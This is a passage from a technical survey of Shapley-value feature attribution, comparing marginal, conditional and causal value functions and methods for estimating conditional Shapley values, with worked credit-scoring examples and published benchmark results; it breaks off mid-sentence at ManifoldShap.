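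Some models extrapolate much worse. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the Boston housing data, which has 506 records and 13 features. The model that fitted held-out data best, with an R² of about 0.92, was a linear regression that also included products of pairs of features, but it extrapolated very badly. Under ordinary shuffling, its most important feature was ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, with an importance of about 220. When the shuffling preserved the relationships between features, ZN's importance dropped to about 0.72. Product terms make this kind of error likely because two values that never occur together can have an enormous product.

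The random forest was much less affected, partly because its predictions are averages of training outcomes and so cannot fall outside their range. The paper describes the effect on the neural network as low too, but also reports that one feature's importance was about four times as high under ordinary shuffling as under restricted shuffling. How well a model predicts held-out data is therefore a poor guide to how it extrapolates, and a smooth or bounded model can still produce misleading attributions. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the forests never produced an extreme output, but a feature with no effect was still rated as important.

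Borgonovo and colleagues also repeated the ten-feature simulation, and their results show that whether shuffling gives the correct answer depends on how that answer is defined. Hooker and Mentch define the correct ranking by the coefficients, so the first two features should tie with the next three whatever the correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues instead count only the variation that the other features do not already account for. By this definition, the correct importance of each of the first two features falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation parameter rises from 0 to 0.9, which puts them below a feature whose coefficient is only 0.5. Ordinary shuffling then gives the wrong answer even for the linear model, whose outputs away from the data are almost exactly right. Better extrapolation would not remove this discrepancy, because shuffling measures a different quantity.

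### How those outputs enter an attribution

Model k = 10·x1 + 40·x1·(1 − x2) matches f = 10·x1 on every record but returns 50 for the impossible input (1,0). To explain (1,1) with marginal draws, the method fills in missing values from (0,0) half the time and from (1,1) the other half:

| Columns kept | Inputs queried | Outputs of k | Average for k | Average for f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0,0), (1,1) | 0, 10 | 5 | 5 |
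| x1 | (1,0), (1,1) | 50, 10 | 30 | 10 |
| x2 | (0,1), (1,1) | 0, 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Both | (1,1) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For k, the bank's column x1 adds 25 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its attribution is 15. The agency's column x2 adds 0 if it comes first and −20 if it comes second, so its attribution is −10. For f, the attributions are 5 and 0.

The whole difference comes from the output of 50. If k returned −30 at (1,0) instead, the attributions would be −5 and 10, and the agency's column would seem to help the applicant, although no real score would have changed.

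An applicant who reads that the agency's record lowered her score by 10 points will probably conclude that people like her would score higher without it, but no data support that conclusion. The number still correctly describes the program, since k's output does fall from 50 to 10 when x2 changes from 0 to 1 and x1 stays at 1. The applicant's mistake would be to treat a fact about how the program responds to any possible input as a fact about how it treats applicants.

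Borgonovo and colleagues found something similar in a fitted model. In the Boston data, a house worth 8.8, with a predicted value of 6.0, had a SHAP value of 448 for its property-tax rate. The average house was worth about 22.5, and the attributions have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, about −16.5, so the other features' attributions must have totalled roughly −465. One of the predictions used to compute these attributions was −1,000, which makes no sense as a house value. Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that SHAP's design makes these values unreliable. Large attributions that nearly cancel are at least a warning sign, and a user could check for them without knowing where the data support ends.

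In the loan example from *RelShap*, KernelSHAP gave life stage the largest attribution, 0.2299, for a rejected applicant. When Lee and colleagues allowed only combinations in which life stage matched age, the attribution fell to exactly zero and age became the top feature. They computed both sets of values over all coalitions and background records, so sampling noise cannot explain the change. The model may still have used the life-stage column, so the first number was not necessarily an extrapolation error. The restriction changes which inputs the method queries, but it also changes how the two columns share credit, because a coalition that contains age already fixes life stage.

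People can also exploit this dependence on unrealistic inputs. Researchers have shown that a model that treats real people unfairly can look fair in LIME and SHAP explanations.

### Explanations with a known answer

Frye and colleagues tested marginal draws on a problem in which the cause of each prediction was known. They generated datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features each. A hidden coin flip set each point's typical value to 0 or 1. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of that value. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, classified every point correctly. The outliers were unusual because their first five features differed from the rest, so they counted an explanation of an outlier as correct only if those five features had the five largest Shapley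 values.

A quarter of the explanations based on marginal draws were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest. Conditional draws gave far fewer errors at every noise level. In one example, marginal draws gave the seventh feature more credit than the second, fourth and fifth.

Suppose an outlier's last 15 features are close to 1 and a coalition keeps ten of them. Half the time, the record that fills in the other ten features belongs to the group with values close to 0. The altered input then has ten features near 1 and ten near 0, so the detector flags it as an outlier before the analyst has added any of the five features that caused the original alarm. Those five therefore get less credit than they should.

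However, the detector correctly flags such a mixture, because marginal draws create exactly the kind of anomaly it was built to find. The experiment therefore shows that unrealistic inputs can spoil an explanation even when the model handles them sensibly. It is also a hard case for marginal draws, since the whole task is to detect broken correlations. Conditional draws had an unusual advantage, too, because Frye and colleagues knew the distributions and did not have to estimate them.

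Their other experiments concern global Shapley values, which average the attributions for the probability that a model gives to the correct class. These values add up to the model's accuracy beyond what the class proportions alone would provide. A negative value for a feature suggests that the model would be more accurate without it.

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether an abalone, a shellfish, was older than the median age. Its eight inputs included three lengths and four weights, all closely correlated. The network's test accuracy was 78%. One feature had a large negative global value with marginal draws, whereas the values were positive with conditional draws.

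A small simulation produced the same pattern. It had two yes-or-no features, which Frye and colleagues suggest reading as severe disease and intensive treatment, and an outcome that stands for death. Patients with severe disease are more likely to receive intensive treatment and to die, but among patients with the same severity, treatment slightly lowers the risk. Marginal draws gave treatment a negative global value because they put too much weight on cases such as a mildly ill patient who gets intensive treatment and dies. Such cases are rare in the data but do occur, and the decision tree matched the true process exactly, so the problem was the weight on unusual inputs rather than bad predictions for them. Both problems may have affected the abalone network, and we can't tell them apart from its results.

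### When unusual inputs matter

Deployed models do receive inputs unlike their training data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses changes in attributions to detect such shifts. In one of its tests, Asian respondents appear as a new category in census data on income. Clerical errors can also produce records that ought to be impossible. If the credit agency mistakenly lists a home owner as a tenant, model k awards that applicant 50 points instead of 10. A bank would want to know this before deploying the model.

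Outputs on unrealistic inputs also matter to someone looking for faults. Mase and colleagues want explanations to use only observed data, but one reason they give for interpreting a model is that an analyst may spot a flaw and realise that the model will not work well elsewhere. Methods that stay close to the data can miss such flaws. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model with a sharp threshold far from any observed point. Suppose a bank's model rejects everyone with debts above 500,000, but no past applicant owed more than 200,000. Small changes to real applicants' data would never reveal the rule. Hooker and Mentch also say that LIME does not suffer from extrapolation, but this is much more accurate for versions that sample tightly around the input than for the default tabular code, whose sampling is hardly local.

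These are better reasons to query a model on unusual inputs than to average the results into the explanation of an ordinary applicant. An auditor can learn that k's score at (1,0) is 50 by querying it there, but cannot recover that score from the marginal attributions of 15 and −10 alone, because models with other scores at (1,0) can have the same attributions. It also matters whether an unusual input could describe a real person. An applicant with a debt of 500,000 may apply next month, but a record of someone who finished school before being born will appear only through a data-entry error.

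Another defence of marginal values is that they may be easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that marginal draws often create impossible combinations, and that drawing every missing feature separately makes this worse. Yet analysts in the study rated the version with separate draws the clearest. The paper suggests that people may find it easier to follow changes to one input at a time than to reason about complex distributions. The ratings show how clear analysts found the explanations, but a clear explanation can still rely on a prediction of −1,000 for a house.

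The extrapolation argument is strongest when the question concerns real cases. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) treats extrapolation as a genuine drawback when an analyst wants to know which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data, rather than what happens when somebody intervenes on them. The 50 at (1,0) is a legitimate part of the answer for a programmer who wants to know how k responds to each of its inputs, but not for an applicant who wants to know how the bank scores people like her.

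Conditional draws avoid that output, so the 50 points do not affect the attributions. However, *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) objects that conditional values can assign a feature part of a contribution that does not causally belong to it.

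## Should a feature the model never uses receive credit?

The model f = 10·x1 ignores the credit agency's column x2, yet conditional Shapley values give x2 an attribution of 2.5, while marginal Shapley values give it zero. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the disagreement over such cases the indirect influence debate. One view is that x2 deserves no credit because changing it alone never changes the output of f, and the other is that it deserves credit for the information it carries about x1.

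### Observing a value and setting it

Janzing and colleagues base their case for marginal draws on a distinction from Judea Pearl's work on causality, between observing a value and setting it. Suppose a hidden cause Z influences three features, X1, X2 and X3, and these features influence an outcome Y. Someone who observes that X1 equals x1 also learns something about Z, and therefore about X2 and X3. The average of Y among such cases mixes the effect of X1 with the effects of the other two. Someone who sets X1 to x1 by hand learns nothing about Z, so X2 and X3 keep their usual distribution:

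E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = average of E[Y | x1, X2, X3], with X2 and X3 drawn together, regardless of x1.

The word "do" means that somebody sets the value. Setting X1 breaks its link with X2 and X3 but leaves those two correlated with each other. The formula therefore supports taking all the removed features from the same record, as joint marginal draws do.

In the two-column example, Z is whether the applicant really owns a home. An analyst who observes a yes in the agency's column learns that the bank's column is also yes. If the analyst instead types "yes" into the agency's column of every application, the bank's column and the scores don't change, so x2 receives no credit.

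To extend this to any model, Janzing and colleagues separate the true features of a person from the values that somebody feeds into the program. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can change an input without changing the person. Whatever the causal relations among the true features, the inputs cause the program's output. An intervention on the inputs in S therefore gives

E[output | do(inputs in S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

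which is the marginal value function. The analyst needs no causal knowledge about the world outside the computer.

The derivation is hard to fault as an account of how the program responds to its inputs, but it assumes that the explanation should describe those responses. It also doesn't rule out unrealistic inputs, since an analyst can type "yes" into one column and "no" into the other.

*Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) describes marginal values as explaining the function f, and conditional values as explaining the random variable f(X), the output as it varies across the population. Because the two columns are always equal, 10·X1 and 10·X2 are the same random variable, so an explanation of that variable has no basis for favouring either column.

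### Credit for information

Frye and colleagues defend conditional values as a measure of how much the model depends on the information in each feature. Their main theoretical argument concerns a perfect model. Suppose the model's probability for class y equals the true probability p(y | x) for every input. The conditional value function then becomes

v(S) = ∫ p(x_R | x_S)·p(y | x_S, x_R) dx_R = p(y | x_S).

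The integral averages over the removed features, given the kept ones, and yields the probability of y given only the kept features. So v(S) is the best possible prediction from the kept features' values, and a feature receives credit for improving such predictions.

Suppose that half of all applicants own a home, and that 90% of owners and 50% of the others repay their loans. A model that uses only the bank's column returns exactly these probabilities. For an owner, v(∅) is 0.7 and the value of every other coalition is 0.9, so each column gets a credit of 0.1. The equal credit reflects the fact that the bank could delete either column, train a new model on the other and predict just as well.

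Frye and colleagues used survey data about drug use to test this link with retraining. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they had taken mushrooms or ecstasy. With so few possible answers, they could make conditional draws directly from the data. They then trained a separate forest on every subset of the features, 1,024 in all, and computed Shapley values using each forest's accuracy as the value of its subset. A feature's Shapley value is then the average gain in accuracy from adding it to the training data. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional global values, although they show the agreement only as a bar chart. TreeSHAP's values were closer to the marginal ones, but larger for the most predictive feature, which trees tend to split on first.

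If this agreement holds generally, conditional values offer a way to learn which features predict the outcome without training 2^d models. But their usefulness for this depends on how good the model is. A model that gives every applicant the same score has conditional attributions of zero, even if home ownership predicts repayment. All perfect models of the same data get the same conditional attributions, whichever columns they use. That suits a researcher who wants to know what predicts LSD use, but doesn't help a bank that wants to know whether it can stop buying the agency's data without changing its software. The bank can do this with model f, and the relevant number is the marginal value of x2, which is zero.

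### Proxies for a protected attribute

Sometimes the user wants to find indirect influence. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, in which lenders refused loans by neighbourhood and so excluded ethnic minorities without an explicit rule about ethnicity. Suppose the model is still 10·x1, but x1 is now the applicant's neighbourhood, x2 is their ethnic group, and the two coincide in every record. Marginal values give ethnic group zero, while conditional values give it 2.5. Kumar and colleagues connect the conditional approach with 2018 work by Adler and colleagues, which measures the information in a feature by trying to predict it from the others.

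Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite mistake, that a non-zero conditional value could lead an auditor to believe a model is sensitive to a feature it is forbidden to use and does not use. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression in 442 patients. Only three of the ten features had non-zero coefficients: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven, which included age and sex, still received non-zero conditional values.

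One kind of audit checks whether the program reads the attribute, and the other checks whether its scores vary with it. Even for the second kind, the Shapley value of 2.5 is an odd measure. In the redlining example, the applicant's ethnic group scores 10 on average and the other group scores 0. Knowing the group alone raises the expected score by 5 points, from 5 to 10, but the Shapley formula gives half of that to the neighbourhood column. An auditor who wants to know how scores differ between groups can compare the groups' average scores.

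### Duplicate columns and rare values

The credit that one column loses to another also depends on how many columns somebody chose to include. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of a feature. Suppose a model gives 24 points to applicants who have both a steady job and a home, and nothing to anyone else. Half of all applicants have a steady job and half own a home, independently. For an applicant with both, the conditional Shapley values are:

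| Columns explained | Job | Home (bank) | Home (agency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and the bank's column | 9 | 9 | not included |
| Job and both home columns | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The average score is 6 when neither fact is known, 12 when one is known and 24 when both are, so whichever fact comes later adds more. When there are two home columns, job comes after at least one of them in two thirds of the orders instead of half. Its share therefore rises from 9 to 10, and the two home columns together get 8 instead of 9. Kumar and colleagues warn that if one of the duplicates is a protected attribute and the other is not, two fairness audits of what is effectively the same function can give different results.

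Christopher Frye and co-authors had earlier proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which address this by averaging only over orders that put causes before their effects. If the agency copies its data from the bank, its column always comes after the bank's and gets zero. Kumar and colleagues expect the other attributions to return to what they were without the copy. That doesn't happen here if the three remaining orders count equally, since job still gets 10 and the bank's column gets 8.

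Rare values cause a more basic problem. The obvious way to estimate a conditional average is to average the model's outputs over the records that match the applicant on the kept features. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant who shares no feature value with any other record, which is common for continuous features such as exact income. Keeping any feature then leaves only the applicant's own record, so the first feature added gets the whole difference from the overall average and the others get nothing. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model. If the applicant scores 62, the average is 52 and there are four features, each gets 2.5.

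Sundararajan and Najmi observe that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would therefore make all ten attributions identical, even though the model uses only three features. They tried smoothing, which counts records as matches if they lie within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the patient on each kept feature. The two settings gave different attributions, and it was unclear how much smoothing to use. This objection applies to the estimate, not the definition, because an analyst who knew the exact conditional distribution would not need to search for matching records. With real data, however, the analyst has to choose an estimator, and that choice affects the attributions.

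Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal values a catch-22. To compute conditional values, an analyst must model how the features relate, in principle with a separate distribution for each of the 2^d coalitions, and decide which related columns count as separate features. Marginal values avoid that work but are subject to the extrapolation problem.

Kumar and colleagues advise against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. But the difficulty varies between applications. If the features are independent, the two versions give the same values, so there is no need to choose between them. With ten yes-or-no features and plenty of records, as in the LSD experiment, the conditional distributions are manageable. The problem is hardest to avoid with many correlated, continuous features.

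### Letting the purpose decide

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. Marginal values suit explanations meant to be true to the model, and conditional values suit those meant to be true to the data.

This is a sensible way to settle most of the dispute. A programmer who wants to know which columns f reads should give x2 zero, and a researcher who wants to know which columns predict the score should give it credit. But the two labels oversimplify slightly. Marginal values also depend on data, since they compare the applicant with a background population. Conditional values also depend on the model, and they describe the relation between features and outcomes only as well as the model does.

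Some users want a third kind of answer. An applicant may ask whether buying a home would raise her score. That depends on which other features would change as a result, which she can't work out from correlations alone.

### Drawing replacements from a causal graph

Causal Shapley values are meant for explanations that take such effects into account. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the value function as

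v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for changes to the program's inputs, but here the intervention changes the features in the world. If a kept feature causes a removed one, the removed feature responds to the change. The other removed features keep their usual distribution. The analyst therefore needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

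Heskes and colleagues compare four graphs for two correlated features and a model that uses only one of them. The same comparison works for f = 10·x1 and the two identical columns:

| Why the columns agree | Average score after setting x2 to 1 | Causal Shapley values (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| The bank copies the agency's record | 10 | (2.5, 2.5) |
| The agency copies the bank's record | 5 | (5, 0) |
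| Both record the true ownership | 5 | (5, 0) |
| Each updates its record from the other's | 10 | (2.5, 2.5) |

The data and the model are the same in every row, so marginal values would always be (5, 0) and conditional values would always be (2.5, 2.5). Causal values give the unused column credit only when changing it would change the column the model uses.

Heskes and colleagues also divide each attribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in output when a feature takes its actual value and the distribution of the other missing features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. In the first row of the table, all of x2's credit is indirect. Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values, which include only direct effects, leave out root causes with strong indirect effects, such as genetic markers.

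A model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather illustrates the difference between marginal and causal values. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012, when the temperature was 13 °C, and 6,241 for 3 December, when it was 13.27 °C. Although 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December, marginal values explained both predictions in much the same way, mainly by temperature. Causal values divided the credit between season and temperature, so they explained the two days differently.

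Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to season because it always came before the weather in the order. These values depend on the assumed order even when the earlier feature has no causal effect on the later one. For example, a model might return 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. For an input with output 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, although the data and the model are unchanged. Causal values that average over all orders stay the same.

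An analyst can compute causal values without a complete causal graph. For the bike data, Heskes and colleagues specified only that the long-term trend comes first, then the season, then the weather. The analyst must also say whether the features within each group are correlated because they share a cause or because they influence one another. The method then estimates conditional distributions from the data, so it has the same estimation problem as conditional values and can take much more computation than marginal values. The case for it rests partly on psychological theories about how people explain events, and Heskes and colleagues call for user studies to test whether the results meet practitioners' needs.

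### Suppressor variables

Readers may also take an attribution as evidence about what causes the real outcome, as opposed to the model's output. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when that is justified for a simple measure: the average change in the prediction when an analyst switches one yes-or-no input from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest alone. They prove that this average is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome, on four conditions:

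- the statistical dependencies in the data match those implied by the causal graph;
- the model has learned the true conditional probabilities;
- no relevant variable is missing;
- no feature is a consequence of the outcome.

Medical tests often violate the last condition, because a disease causes the test result. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified equation,

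glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrates + 40·diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and carbohydrates are measured in grams. Breakfasts average 60 g, with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so the size of a breakfast alone reveals nothing about the disease. Together with the glucose reading, it reveals a great deal. At a reading of 129, the probability of diabetes is about 91% after a breakfast of 35 g, 15% after one of 60 g and 0.3% after one of 85 g, because a large breakfast explains a high reading without diabetes.

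Carbohydrate intake is a suppressor variable here, which means it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. An accurate model has to use it, and a large breakfast gets a negative Shapley value, as if it protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe show that this happens both with Shapley values based on ordinary conditional probabilities and with Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values. The misleading association is an example of collider bias, and it comes from conditioning on the glucose reading, which both breakfast and diabetes affect.

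Their method, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, keeps the usual weights but treats the feature being scored differently from the features that form its context. The importance of feature j in context S is

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

where Y is the real outcome. The analyst observes the feature but intervenes on its context. If somebody sets the glucose level artificially, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so the size of the breakfast again reveals nothing about the disease and gets a score of zero. When glucose is the feature being scored, the formula still takes breakfast into account. The benefit of correcting for breakfast thus counts towards glucose.

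In a second simulated example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed this. Martin and Haufe also compared the two methods on real measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph. One protein had a slight positive association with the target on its own. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, but its cc-Shapley values kept the positive association. This evidence is weaker than the simulations. Agreement with single-feature associations is an imperfect standard, since Martin and Haufe argue that such associations miss interactions.

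The method needs a causal graph with no hidden common causes, and it fits two models for every combination of feature and context. Its scores generally don't add up to the difference between a prediction and the average. The formula contains the real outcome Y and not the model f, so the scores are not attributions for any particular black box and would be the same for a trained model that ignored the glucose reading.

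## Drawing replacements from a learned model of the data

An analyst who chooses conditional values as the target has to estimate the conditional distributions, because the dataset doesn't include them. Every coalition except the empty and the complete one needs its own distribution for the removed features, so d features require 2^d − 2 distributions. That is 14 for a loan application with four features and 16,382 for a census record with 14.

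Looking up matching records stops working once more than a few features must match. Suppose a bank has 100,000 past applicants and sorts each feature into 20 equally common bands. If the features are independent, about 5,000 people share the current applicant's band on one feature, 250 on two and 12 or 13 on three. On five features, the expected number of matches is 0.03. Correlated features leave more matches, but requiring exact values instead of bands leaves far fewer.

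*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares two approaches to the problem. One is to estimate the conditional distribution, draw a few hundred replacements from it and average the model's outputs. The other is to learn the average output directly by regression, without estimating the distribution.

### Sampling from an estimated distribution

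In 2021, Aas, Jullum and Løland proposed three samplers for continuous features. Their nearest-record method measures how far each past record lies from the explained input on the kept features only. It turns these distances into weights w_k and uses the closest records until they hold, for example, 95% of the total weight. The estimate is

v(S) ≈ Σ_k w_k·f(x_S, x_R of record k) / Σ_k w_k.

The user sets a width that controls how fast the weights fall with distance. A very large width weights every record equally, which gives the marginal value, while a very small one makes the result depend on a handful of records. Even a close match can produce an impossible row. If a 23-year-old's record is given the job tenure of a 24-year-old who has spent nine years in the same job, the new row describes someone who started at 14.

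The Gaussian method assumes that the features jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution. It estimates their means μ and covariance matrix Σ once, and a formula then covers every coalition. Given the kept features, the removed ones are again normal, with

mean = μ_R + Σ_RS·Σ_SS⁻¹·(x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_RR − Σ_RS·Σ_SS⁻¹·Σ_SR,

where Σ_RS contains the covariances between removed and kept features. Suppose applicants' ages average 40 with a standard deviation of 12, their years in the job average 10 with a standard deviation of 8, and the correlation is 0.7. For an applicant aged 23, the formula gives years in the job a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 5.7. About 36% of the draws are then negative, and another 15% exceed the eight years possible for someone who started work at 15. Half the queries are impossible, although the means, spreads and correlation are exactly right.

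The copula method drops the assumption that each feature is normally distributed. It replaces each value with the normal score of the same rank, samples as in the Gaussian method and converts the results back to the original scale. It never returns negative years in a job, because the data contain none, but it can still return more than eight years for the 23-year-old. It also assumes that dependence is symmetrical and that extreme values seldom occur together.

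Two samplers are more flexible and also accept categorical columns. For each coalition, the conditional-tree method fits a tree that sorts past records by their kept features, then draws the removed values from records in the applicant's leaf. VAEAC trains a single neural network to reproduce features hidden from it and uses that network for all coalitions.

An inaccurate sampler lets off-support outputs back into the attribution. In the two-column example, suppose that when one column is kept at 1, the sampler wrongly gives the other a 0 with probability e. For the input (1,1), the attributions become:

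| Model | Attributions | e = 0 | e = 0.05 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 10·x1 | (2.5 + 5e, 2.5 − 5e) | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.75, 2.25) | (5, 0) |
| k = 10·x1 + 40·x1·(1 − x2) | (2.5 + 25e, 2.5 − 25e) | (2.5, 2.5) | (3.75, 1.25) | (15, −10) |

At e = 0.5 the sampler ignores the kept column, so the results are the marginal values. A 5% error gives the first column of k three times as much credit as the second. The same error has much less effect on f, whose outputs at the impossible inputs are less extreme.

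### Learning the average output by regression

Among all constants c, the conditional average of f(X) is the one that minimises the expected squared error (f(X) − c)². A least-squares regression that predicts the model's output from the kept features therefore estimates v(S). The procedure for one coalition is:

1. Run the black box on the training records.
2. Delete the columns outside the coalition.
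3. Fit a regression that predicts the recorded outputs from the remaining columns.
4. Evaluate it at the applicant's kept values.

The method needs the black box's outputs only at real records and at the input being explained. The models f, h and k from the two-column example agree on every record, so they get identical attributions even if the regression is poor.

Errors in the regression still affect the attributions. Suppose a model returns x1·x2 and ignores a third feature, and all three features are independent, with values spread evenly around zero. For an input with x1 = x2 = 2, the output is 4 and the correct conditional values are (2, 2, 0). A linear regression can't represent the product, so it estimates zero for every coalition except the complete one, for which the method uses the true output. The Shapley formula then divides the 4 equally among the three features, giving the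 unused feature 1.33. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to 4, so the effect that the regression missed is spread over all the features.

With d features, fitting a separate regression for each coalition requires 2^d − 2 fits. One joint regression can replace them if its input also marks which features are missing. Olsen and colleagues call this "surrogate regression", though it is unrelated to LIME's surrogate. Its training table repeats every record once for each coalition, so 1,000 records become 254,000 rows with eight features and 65.5 million with sixteen.

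### How the estimators compare

Olsen and colleagues first tested the estimators on simulated data with eight normally distributed features. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. They trained models ranging from linear to strongly nonlinear on 1,000 records and explained 250 predictions. Olsen and colleagues knew the conditional distributions, so they could compute the true Shapley values and measure each estimator's average error.

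On Gaussian data, the Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate, as expected. When Olsen and colleagues switched to the skewed, heavy-tailed Burr distribution, the Gaussian method did worse. A sampler that assumed a Burr distribution was the most accurate, and VAEAC was generally second. Marginal draws did well when features were uncorrelated but were often the least accurate when correlation was high. Separate regressions improved as the correlation rose. Linear regressions worked best for a linear model with correlated features, but did poorly when the model contained products of features.

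For real data nobody knows the true Shapley values, so the study used a score that Frye and colleagues had proposed:

MSE_v = average over coalitions and test records of (f(x) − v̂(S))²,

where v̂(S) is the estimated value. Its expected value is the estimator's squared error plus a constant that is the same for every estimator. A lower score is therefore better, but nobody knows the lowest possible score. The score also measures errors in v and not in the attributions, where errors from different coalitions can cancel. In the simulations, the two measures ranked the estimators similarly.

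| Estimator | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 | Wine, 11 | Census income, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 8.68 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Nearest records | 1.54 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Copula | 1.22 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Conditional trees | 1.39 | 0.158 | 0.102 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.17 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
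| Separate random forests | 1.24 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.19 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |

Marginal draws did far worse than every other method in the table on the abalone data, where the measurements have an average correlation of 0.89. The regression that best explained a model usually had the same form as the model, as it did for the abalone model, a projection pursuit regression (which adds up smooth curves), and the wine model, a random forest.

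The results suggest the following choices, which largely follow the study's own recommendations:

| Data | Estimator |
|---|---|
| Hardly any dependence between features | Marginal draws |
| Continuous features, close to normal | Gaussian; copula if single features are skewed |
| Unknown distribution or mixed column types, moderate dependence | VAEAC or conditional trees |
| Strong dependence, up to about a dozen features | Separate regressions of the same form as the model |
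| Many features | VAEAC or a joint regression, perhaps with features in groups |

The last row is the least certain, because the experiments stopped at 14 features. At that size, the separate boosted trees already took 35 days of processor time, the random forests 98 days, and VAEAC 5.5 days.

Regression also does most of its computation in training, before it explains any predictions. For one simulated model that was slow to query, the Gaussian sampling method made almost 16 million queries and took 37 minutes to explain 250 predictions. Separate projection pursuit regressions took 99 seconds to train, then explained all 250 in half a second. A bank that must explain every decision immediately would need regression. With sampling, a researcher who wants to explain several models of the same data can reuse one set of fill-ins.

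### The shapr package

The R package shapr and its Python version shaprpy implement all the main kinds of estimator in the study. For tables with only categorical columns, shapr can also compute the conditional probabilities by counting records. The user must choose the estimator, and shapr reports MSE_v to help compare estimators.

When there are many features, shapr samples coalitions in batches and estimates how much the attributions would vary with a different sample. It stops when the largest standard deviation is below a chosen fraction (one suggested value is 0.01) of the gap between the highest and lowest attribution for the median explained input. Jullum and colleagues report that sampling each coalition together with its complement and correcting the weights can match the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% of the coalitions.

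The reported standard deviations cover only the variation from sampling coalitions, not errors in the estimated conditional distribution. In the example with x1·x2, a run over all eight coalitions would have no sampling error, but the unused feature would still get an attribution of 1.33.

### Tabular foundation models

Separate regression becomes slow because each coalition needs its own training run. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this with TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples and the new rows as a single input and predicts the new rows' outcomes without retraining. For each coalition, Olsen and Christensen gave it examples made up of the kept columns and the black box's outputs.

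In simulations with eight normally distributed features, TabPFN was the most accurate regression method but was less accurate than the Gaussian-type samplers. Averaging eight passes through the network took 210 seconds on a graphics processor, while a single pass took 64 seconds and was almost as accurate.

On real data, the default version with eight passes scored 1.14 on abalone and 0.125 on diabetes, slightly better than every estimator in the table above. It scored 0.029 on the census data, close to the 0.026 of boosted trees, and took about three days instead of 35. A single pass got the same score in under 11 hours. These times compare a graphics processor with ordinary processors, so the difference in computation is smaller than they suggest.

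On the wine data, TabPFN's versions did worse than random forests, scoring between 0.129 and 0.145 against 0.071, and the default version did no better than marginal draws. These results don't support Olsen and Christensen's conclusion that TabPFN is only marginally worse where it is not the best method. The model being explained was itself a random forest, whose output changes in steps, and TabPFN also did worse in the simulations when the model was a random forest. TabPFN's speed advantage also depends on which method it is compared with. On abalone data with an eighth, categorical feature, TabPFN took 4 minutes and VAEAC 12 hours, but projection pursuit regressions took less than 4 minutes on an ordinary processor and scored nearly the same as VAEAC.

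TabPFN did badly when Olsen and Christensen gave it the complete table once and marked the removed features as missing in the rows to predict. The default version's score for abalone worsened from 1.14 to 6.50, probably because its training data contained few tables with entire columns missing. Lars Olsen is an author of the comparative study, the shapr paper and this test, so most of the evidence on these estimators comes from one group.

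### Marginal draws inside an estimated region

ManifoldShap, the method proposed in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, needs no conditional distributions. It makes marginal draws but uses only those that land in a chosen region Z:

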